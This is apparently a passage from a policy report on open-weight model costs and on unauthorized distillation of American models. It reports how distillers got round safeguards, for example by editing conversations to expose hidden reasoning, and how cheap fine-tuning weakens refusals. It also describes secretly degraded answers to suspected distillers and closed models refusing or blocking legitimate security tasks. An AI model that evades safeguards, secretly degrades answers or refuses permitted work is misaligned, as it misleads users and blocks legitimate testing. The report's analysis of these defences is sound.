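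Epoch AI now considers that series weak evidence, partly because it leaves out the long outputs of reasoning models. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) instead gives a very rough estimate that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of three in those eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of about five per year.

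Gundlach and colleagues arrived at the same range on average, but the rate varied widely. On one science benchmark, prices fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7 in the lowest. List prices fell more slowly than either average. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, a fall of less than a factor of two per year. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from cheap models catching up with expensive ones.

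Nobody has measured how much of this price decline comes from sparsity or distillation. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of competition by dividing the rate of price decline for closed models by the rate for open ones. They found that better algorithms, a category that includes sparsity and distillation, explained more of the decline than either competition or better hardware. They suggest that prices may have fallen faster at high scores because of heavier use of the two techniques. Epoch AI also gives distillation as a leading example of how costs fall, but doesn't estimate its effect.

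Developers don't separate the causes in their own figures either. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2 did, but attributes this gain to a combination of greater sparsity, two architecture changes and better training data.

### What DeepSeek charges

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists these prices for V4, in dollars per million tokens. They took effect on 16 August 2026:

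| | V4-Flash, off-peak | V4-Flash, peak | V4-Pro, off-peak | V4-Pro, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input already in the cache | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| New input | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| Output | 0.66 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 3.96 |

Peak hours are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, roughly the working day in China. Since 10 September DeepSeek has also sold a newer model, V4.1 Flash, at off-peak prices of $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026).

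V4-Pro's price has both fallen and risen since its launch in April, when output cost $3.48. A promotion cut that to $0.87, and Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* (2026) reported in May that the lower price would stay. Three months later, the off-peak price was more than twice as high, and the peak price was above the launch price.

Chip supply probably explains part of this. DeepSeek initially charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash and blamed a shortage of high-end computing capacity, according to a Reuters report relayed by Digital Pakistan. Pro has less than four times as many active parameters as Flash, and it now costs three times as much.

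Open weights give users some protection against price rises, because other companies can serve the same model. Doubleword, a smaller host, sells V4-Flash at $0.09 per million tokens of new input and $0.18 per million of output, though it offers immediate answers only in limited volume. It also charges $0.02 per million for cached input, so it isn't cheaper for everyone. A coding job that rereads 10 million cached tokens, adds 500,000 new ones and writes 100,000 costs about 25 cents from DeepSeek off-peak and 26 cents from Doubleword.

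### Kimi K3: open weights that few can run

Kimi K3 is among the strongest models anyone can download. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* cites an independent index on which K3 scored 57.1. The leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 59.9, and the next-highest open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1.

Moonshot's model card confirms that the model has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, and uses 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), which follows from the published dimensions. Each expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or 33 million weights, so 896 experts in each of 92 sparse layers have 2.72 trillion weights in total. At 4 bits per weight, plus one byte of scaling information for every 32 weights, the experts take up 1.45 terabytes. The remaining parameters, nearly 60 billion, stay in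 a larger format, as SemiAnalysis notes, and at two bytes each they add about 0.11 terabytes.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to serve K3 efficiently to many users, but fewer can hold the model. The model card lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. Eight of those chips have a little over two terabytes of memory, so K3 fits with some room for users' caches.

Renting even eight chips is expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for much older chips, eight would cost $140,000 per year and 64 would cost $1.1 million. K3's API charges $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output. A company that sends a billion input tokens and receives 100 million output tokens per year would pay $4,500. It would need about 30 times that volume before renting eight chips became cheaper, even without counting staff.

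The licence also limits who can sell access. Moonshot AI lets anyone use, modify and redistribute K3, but with two conditions:

- A company that sells access to language models, and whose revenue including affiliates exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.
- A product with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

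Neither condition applies to purely internal use. K2's licence had only the second condition, and DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, which has no such conditions. The rights that come with open weights can therefore differ considerably between models.

### What runs on a laptop or a desktop

A distilled student model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, less than 1/400 the size of K3's download, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. If the laptop's memory supplies 100 gigabytes per second, the model can generate at most about 28 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

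Sparse models can also run on modest machines if the experts stay in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on AI chips. The parts that every token uses go on a graphics card, and the processor runs the few chosen experts. For each token, V4-Flash uses 6 experts in each of 43 layers, or about 3.5 gigabytes of expert weights, which is as much as the 7-billion-parameter student reads in total. A desktop whose memory supplies 90 gigabytes per second could therefore reach about 26 tokens per second for a single user. But it has to store all 147 gigabytes of experts, and long prompts are slow because ordinary processors calculate far more slowly than AI chips.

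For K3, the same arrangement needs about 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, plus chips that can hold the other 110 gigabytes. Each token requires reading 26 gigabytes of expert weights, so a server whose memory supplies 500 gigabytes per second could write at most 19 tokens per second. A well-equipped laboratory could study K3 this way but couldn't serve it to the public.

Open models that run on the same hardware have improved quickly. A community article on Hugging Face compared the best ones for a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Their score on one index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The last model was a heavily compressed V4-Flash, and the compression may have reduced its abilities in ways the score doesn't reflect.

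### How far open and small models trail

The measurements below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and its studies of general ability and gaming hardware:

| Models | Months behind the best closed models | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Open models of any size, general ability | 4 | May 2026 |
| Open models of any size, furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 | September 2026 |
| Open models of any size, hacking | 6 to 7 | October 2026 |
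| Models that fit on one gaming chip | 6 to 12 | August 2025 |

Only the last row is about small models, and it is more than a year old. The gap for open models overall was about three months in October 2025 and had widened slightly by May, so the gap for small models may have grown too. Epoch AI cautions that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, and that heavily distilled ones seem more brittle. Both would make the lag in everyday use longer than the table shows.

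In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a model running on a single gaming chip with 32 gigabytes of memory will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already behind the best closed models, so the implied lag behind those models is closer to two years. This is one speaker's forecast, but GLM-5.2 is a strong coding agent, and small models may well take longer to catch up on long tasks than on exam questions.

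### What it costs to modify a model

Modifying a model takes little computation once it fits in memory. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared low-compute ways of adapting three sparse models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. Training small add-ons to the experts gave an average score of 68.6% on the new tasks, compared with 61.7% for add-ons to attention, and did less damage to general knowledge.

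In one case, training an add-on of about 40 million weights, 0.13% of the model, enabled Qwen3-30B to classify users' requests with 82% accuracy. Its score on a general exam fell by only 0.3 points. The frozen model takes 61 gigabytes of memory, and training the add-on takes less than one gigabyte more, plus working memory for the text. Training every weight with the usual method would take nearly 500 gigabytes.

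By the rule for training compute, fine-tuning K3 on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes at most 6 × 104 billion × 5 million, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If each chip performs 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, an eight-chip server needs a little over an hour. The chip time would cost about $20, far less than preparing the software and repeating failed runs.

These numbers matter for safety because Budathoki and colleagues used only 15,000 harmless examples to weaken refusals in small models. Li and colleagues show that adapting a sparse model doesn't have to ruin its other abilities, though they didn't test refusals. A developer who publishes weights should therefore assume that some users will remove the safety training. K3's size only limits who can do this on their own machines, since users can also rent hardware.

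### Who benefits from wider access

Researchers benefit most clearly from open weights. Liang and colleagues needed a model's weights to force it to use its old routing, which no ordinary API allows. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where it could control the settings. But academic work on experts has mostly used models far smaller than K3. Publishing the weights of a model with trillions of parameters helps academic researchers only if someone also gives them the hardware to run it.

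How much poorer users benefit depends on which capability they want. Suppose an answer takes 5,000 output tokens, including the reasoning trace. Ignoring input costs, a dollar buys about 300 answers from V4-Flash off-peak, 13 from K3 and 4 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Older capabilities quickly become affordable, but Gundlach and colleagues found that running the newest models keeps getting more expensive. The price trend for a fixed capability therefore overstates how affordable the newest models are becoming.

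DSHR's Blog (2026) gives privacy and independence as the main reasons for running open models in-house. A company with its own copy of a model needn't send its data to a model developer, and no developer can cut it off. The post also argues that in-house models are cheaper, which may be true for small models in constant use but, by the calculations above, rarely for one like K3.

The post relies on *Intelligence per Watt*, a Stanford study of local models with at most 20 billion active parameters. According to a summary by Tunguz, an investor, the share of queries on which local models did as well as cloud models rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. Cloud models were still necessary for long, multi-step reasoning and the hardest technical subjects. People can therefore keep much of their everyday work private, but may have to choose between privacy and quality for the most demanding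 tasks.

### Dangerous skills beyond recall

The main argument against open weights is that nobody can withdraw them or see how people use them. Developers of closed models do intervene in practice. Moonshot ran rival models on its own programming benchmark, which includes some security tasks. Its model card reports that, of 80 tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused one and fell back to another model on 13, while GPT-5.6 Sol's security filter blocked 10. Moonshot was testing the models rather than attacking anything, so such filters also interfere with legitimate work.

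An October 2026 experiment in Epoch AI's collection is the best recent evidence of danger. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3, an open model, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim. If prices for this skill fall at the general rate, by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, the same attack will cost $100 to $200 a year later.

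This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the attacks worked on widely used software. It doesn't show how much harm open models add, since skilled attackers could already do such work and some closed models are more capable. Open weights do change how defenders can respond to misuse. A provider that discovers misuse of its API can tighten its filters that day. With open weights, defenders have only the six to seven months by which open models lag behind closed ones to find and fix flaws using the better closed model.

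K3's hardware needs offer only weak protection. They deter casual misuse, but a criminal group could rent eight chips for a few hundred dollars a day or buy access from a host with few filters. A smaller model distilled from K3 would remove even that obstacle if it kept the dangerous skill.

### Does sparsity concentrate serving?

A sparse model needs very large batches to reach its lowest cost per token, which favours operators with many users. The market for K3 seems to fit this pattern. Outlook Business cites analysts who expect few users to run K3 themselves, and describes large cloud companies as the main route to business customers.

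Sparsity alone, however, probably doesn't limit the market to a few firms. Many companies can afford to rent 64 chips for about a million dollars a year, or even several million for the newest ones. The barrier is lower still for V4-Flash, and Doubleword charges less than DeepSeek for new input and output on that model. Gundlach and colleagues also found that open models offered the best value at low and middle prices in November 2025, which would be hard to explain if a few hosts controlled the market.

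K3's licence may affect who serves it more than its architecture does. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the $20 million limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Smaller hosts can still sell K3, but any that grow past the limit must negotiate with Moonshot. This gives Moonshot a say over most large-scale serving of the model, even though anyone can download it.

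A chip shortage would strengthen the case that a few companies will do most of the serving. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. When chips are scarce, the companies that own them can choose their customers and raise prices, whatever a model's licence allows. This would affect users of dense models too, but it would hurt users of the largest sparse models most because they have the fewest alternatives.

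## Distilling another company's model without permission

A developer can distil a competitor's model without access to its weights, using answers bought through the API. The large American developers forbid customers to train competing models this way, and Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access in China. During 2026, Anthropic and then the US government accused many of China's leading AI companies of evading these rules on a very large scale. Anthropic argues that this is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a copied model gains the original's abilities without its protections.

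### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek since the release of R1 in early 2025. In February 2026 the company told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google described similar attempts to extract abilities from Gemini.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies mostly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, tool use and reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

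In June Anthropic accused Alibaba before the Senate, and the White House ordered government agencies to work with companies against malicious distillation, as Caixin (2026) reports. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the US government threatened investigations and sanctions. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

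Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, followed on 8 September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

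Anthropic's own list for September has seven companies. It omits StepFun and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five of them, over periods of different lengths:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
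| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

One accusation is that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. Some contained passwords and company documents that the customers didn't know they were sending to an American company. If the accusation is right, someone who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the companies' own APIs may have received some of Claude's answers.

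China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations were groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as neutral and common, and accused the United States of double standards because American companies have distilled Chinese models. It promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP.

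### What the counts show

Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and information attached to the requests. Some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. These details make the accusations credible, but outsiders can't check the records behind them. SCSP, which wants to protect the American lead in AI, cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and supports the chip export controls that it says its findings justify.

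The number of exchanges differs from the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its engineering. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's totals may include requests they forwarded only to answer customers.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimates how much text the February figures represent. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to make a real difference, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

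By the same estimate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. The agencies' wording, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", suggests closer to a thousand tokens per exchange, which would make Alibaba's total about 150 billion. That range is too wide to say much about the effect on Alibaba's models. The July figures make DeepSeek's use look far more serious than it did in February, but they can't explain the original V4, which DeepSeek released in April.

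Nobody has measured how much of these companies' progress comes from distilling American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure this. On SCSP's index of more than 50 benchmarks, the lead of the best American models over the best Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the catching up came before the period they describe. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, but the timing doesn't support the idea that these campaigns closed the gap.

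Another reason to doubt that distillation is the core of the strategy is that the strongest models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning. Interconnects points out that a developer can't buy the attempts its model learns from and has to generate them on its own chips. It concluded in February, before the much larger counts, that distillation helps Chinese companies but isn't a crucial factor. A weaker version of the agencies' claim may still be true, since a company short of chips can use a competitor's API as extra computing power, and one whose model lacks a particular skill can add it quickly through distillation.

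A good way to measure the effect of the copied data would be to train two copies of the same base model with the same compute, one with that data and one without. The accused companies could do this, and so could Anthropic with its own model.

### Problems in the advisory

The advisory's dates conflict. It states that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Both came out after that period, and neither can have contributed to the original V3 or R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025.

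The agencies may mean later updates, since DeepSeek continued to release versions of V3 until December 2025. In that case, the end date could be the only error. But the list would then not be evidence of how DeepSeek built the original R1, the model that made the company famous. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, which they don't estimate.

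The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which Moonshot could have distilled without a fraudulent account because OpenAI published the weights for anyone to use. The agencies write that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but they don't say how much. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mostly mentions the Opus models.

None of this disproves the central accusation. It does mean that the lists are poor evidence about any particular model.

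### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic's claim about the safety of copied models has changed over the year. In February it said they were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and in September it said safeguards "do not transfer". In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) made the narrower claim that developers have in practice released such models without safeguards proportionate to their abilities.

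The September wording is plainly right about filters. A filter is separate from the model, so a student can't acquire it by training on the model's text. But a student can learn refusals from examples. Zhang and colleagues made two of their three students safer by training them only on simple refusals. A company that collects programming exchanges, however, will get few refusals, and Budathoki and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken the refusals a student already has.

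Those losses don't depend on permission, since some of the students lost as much when trained without a teacher. A developer that distils its own model can use its existing filters with the student and choose training data that teaches refusals. A company that copies without permission can also do its own safety training, as DeepSeek did for R1. But if it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without filters, as with any open model, however it was trained.

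The best evidence for the October claim concerns Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI had it develop attacks as an agent. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu set out to copy the hacking skills of leading American models. It gave up on Fable because Fable had stronger safeguards. It then had another American company's model solve security challenges and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. GLM-5.3 is also the open model that turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

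These findings make it plausible that copying gave an open model dangerous skills, but they don't show how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from the copied data. Comparing GLM-5.3 with a version trained without that data would help, and would also show whether the copied data weakened refusals or Zhipu had done too little safety training.

Anthropic adds that in its research, distilling a frontier model could help a student model reach dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the copied text contained little about those subjects. Better general reasoning would explain this. If the result holds, developers who want to prevent the spread of dangerous skills have to stop the copying of ordinary reasoning as well as block dangerous requests. Anthropic gives no scores for this research in its September report, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

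Hidden traits are probably a smaller concern here, because Cloud and colleagues found that they pass reliably only between models with the same base, and Claude and the Chinese models presumably don't share one. For the same reason, a Chinese model trained on Claude's outputs is unlikely to pick up any of Claude's good dispositions that don't appear in those outputs.

### Detecting unusual use

A single request from a distiller can look ordinary, so developers search for patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits.

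Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, because the resellers that give Chinese companies access to American models can create more. One network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organization and act against them all together. It also requires some users to verify their identity and has trained classifiers to recognize attempts to extract Claude's reasoning.

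The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Even such a low rate can affect many honest users. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller, and that a classifier blocks 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 from distillers and 999 from honest users.

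Safety testers are more likely than most users to be among the 999, because they often open a new account and send thousands of similar prompts. They may also be charged for requests that are blocked by mistake. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, to make repeated attempts expensive.

Anthropic's defences also cost it revenue. 许 reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. At Fable's output price of $50 per million tokens (Fortune, 2026), a trillion tokens would bring in $50 million. The actual loss per trillion is probably much smaller, because input tokens and other models are cheaper.

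### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are the most valuable text to copy. In a test by Anthropic that 许 describes, a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. A student trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. Hiding the full traces therefore removes part of the benefit of distillation, but a distiller can still learn a lot from the summaries and answers. (The article gives no score for the student before distillation, so the total benefit is unknown.)

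Claude's API returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form. The customer's program sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers found ways to make Claude reveal the hidden text, often by changing earlier parts of the conversation. To prevent this, the API now checks that everything before the reasoning is unchanged and returns an error if it isn't, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. The check applied first to accounts created from 31 August and then, with Fable 5.2 in November, to every account that uses the newest models.

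Legitimate programs also change earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it, add a reminder or replace a tool. Developers must either rewrite these programs or let the API discard the reasoning, and discarding it can greatly increase the output tokens they pay for. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can now use it. This makes stolen transcripts less useful and protects private information in transcripts that users share.

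Outside researchers have a harder time working around hidden reasoning traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied refusals by cutting traces at different points, which nobody outside the company can do when the traces are encrypted. According to Interconnects, prominent early research on reasoning used Gemini's traces before Google hid them. Researchers who need full traces have to use open models, many of which are themselves distilled and may not reason like the closed models most people use.

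### Altering answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. Bad data is worse for a distiller than a refusal because it can damage the student model before anyone notices.

This defence is the most troubling one for everyone else because it is secret. An honest user who gets an error message can complain or try another model, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may rely on it. In the example above, more than half of the altered answers would go to honest users. A safety tester could unknowingly publish results for a degraded model. And if Moonshot and DeepSeek really forwarded customers' requests to Claude, altered answers would have reached people who had never tried to copy anything.

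Researchers have already criticised Anthropic for a similar measure, secretly withholding some of Fable's abilities from people who work on frontier language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that no clear line separates such work from other AI research, including safety research, and that filters often flag harmless requests. The post contrasts this secrecy with Anthropic's filters for hacking, biology and distillation, which openly pass the request to an Opus model. Switching models openly reveals more to distillers about what the filter catches, but it lets testers discard the affected results.

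### Sharing information and restricting access

Companies that share what they know can find campaigns that none of them would see alone. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to a second, and some accounts in that group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Zhipu's switch from Fable to other models shows why one company's defences may only move the problem elsewhere. But sharing may also expose information about customers, some of them wrongly suspected, to competitors and the government.

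Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that conversations bought from third parties are the hardest source to block. Some resellers record their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime used such transcripts. The original requests came from real users with ordinary purposes, so they may show no sign of distillation.

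A developer can also decline to sell its best model to the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't generally available. Restricting access protects a model well but also keeps out honest customers and most independent testers.

Anthropic's early estimates are that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives this as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These estimates can only cover copying that Anthropic detects. Even a 90% cut would have left about 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, nearly the total attributed to all three companies in the February accusation.

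### What the law covers

No clear legal definition of distillation exists in either country. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that this is why American companies have lobbied their government instead of suing. Several existing kinds of law cover part of the problem:

- **Contract.** Training a competing model breaks the terms of service, and the provider can close the account. But a company that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to those terms.
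- **Copyright.** American copyright protects work by human authors, so a developer would struggle to claim text that its model wrote.
- **Trade secrets.** American law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and forbids obtaining it by deception. Answers sold to the public fit this badly. Encrypted reasoning fits it better, so hiding the traces may also strengthen a developer's case in court.
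- **Fraud.** Using stolen credit cards or passwords is illegal whatever the purpose. This is the simplest charge to make, but it applies to the people who created the accounts, and prosecutors would have to connect them to the company that used the data.

Developers have also enforced their terms unevenly. According to Interconnects, academics and makers of open models worried about these bans in 2022 and 2023, then largely stopped because nobody took action against smaller developers. Lichtenberg (2026) describes Anthropic's February accusation as part of a long debate over whether such practices are fraud or standard.

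Some large American companies defend distillation. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, calling distillation essential and asking policymakers not to confuse it with taking data without authorization. The signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial measures rather than sweeping restrictions. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

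Anthropic and the agencies both accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to false identities, stolen accounts and breaches of terms of service. Thinking Machines didn't need to deceive anyone, because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use. China's ministry has called the accusations groundless. Its argument that distillation is common is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban the technique, but it doesn't address the alleged fraud.

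Sanctions would avoid the difficulty of suing a company in China, but they would depend on evidence that the government may not want to publish. They would also come too late for models whose weights are already public.
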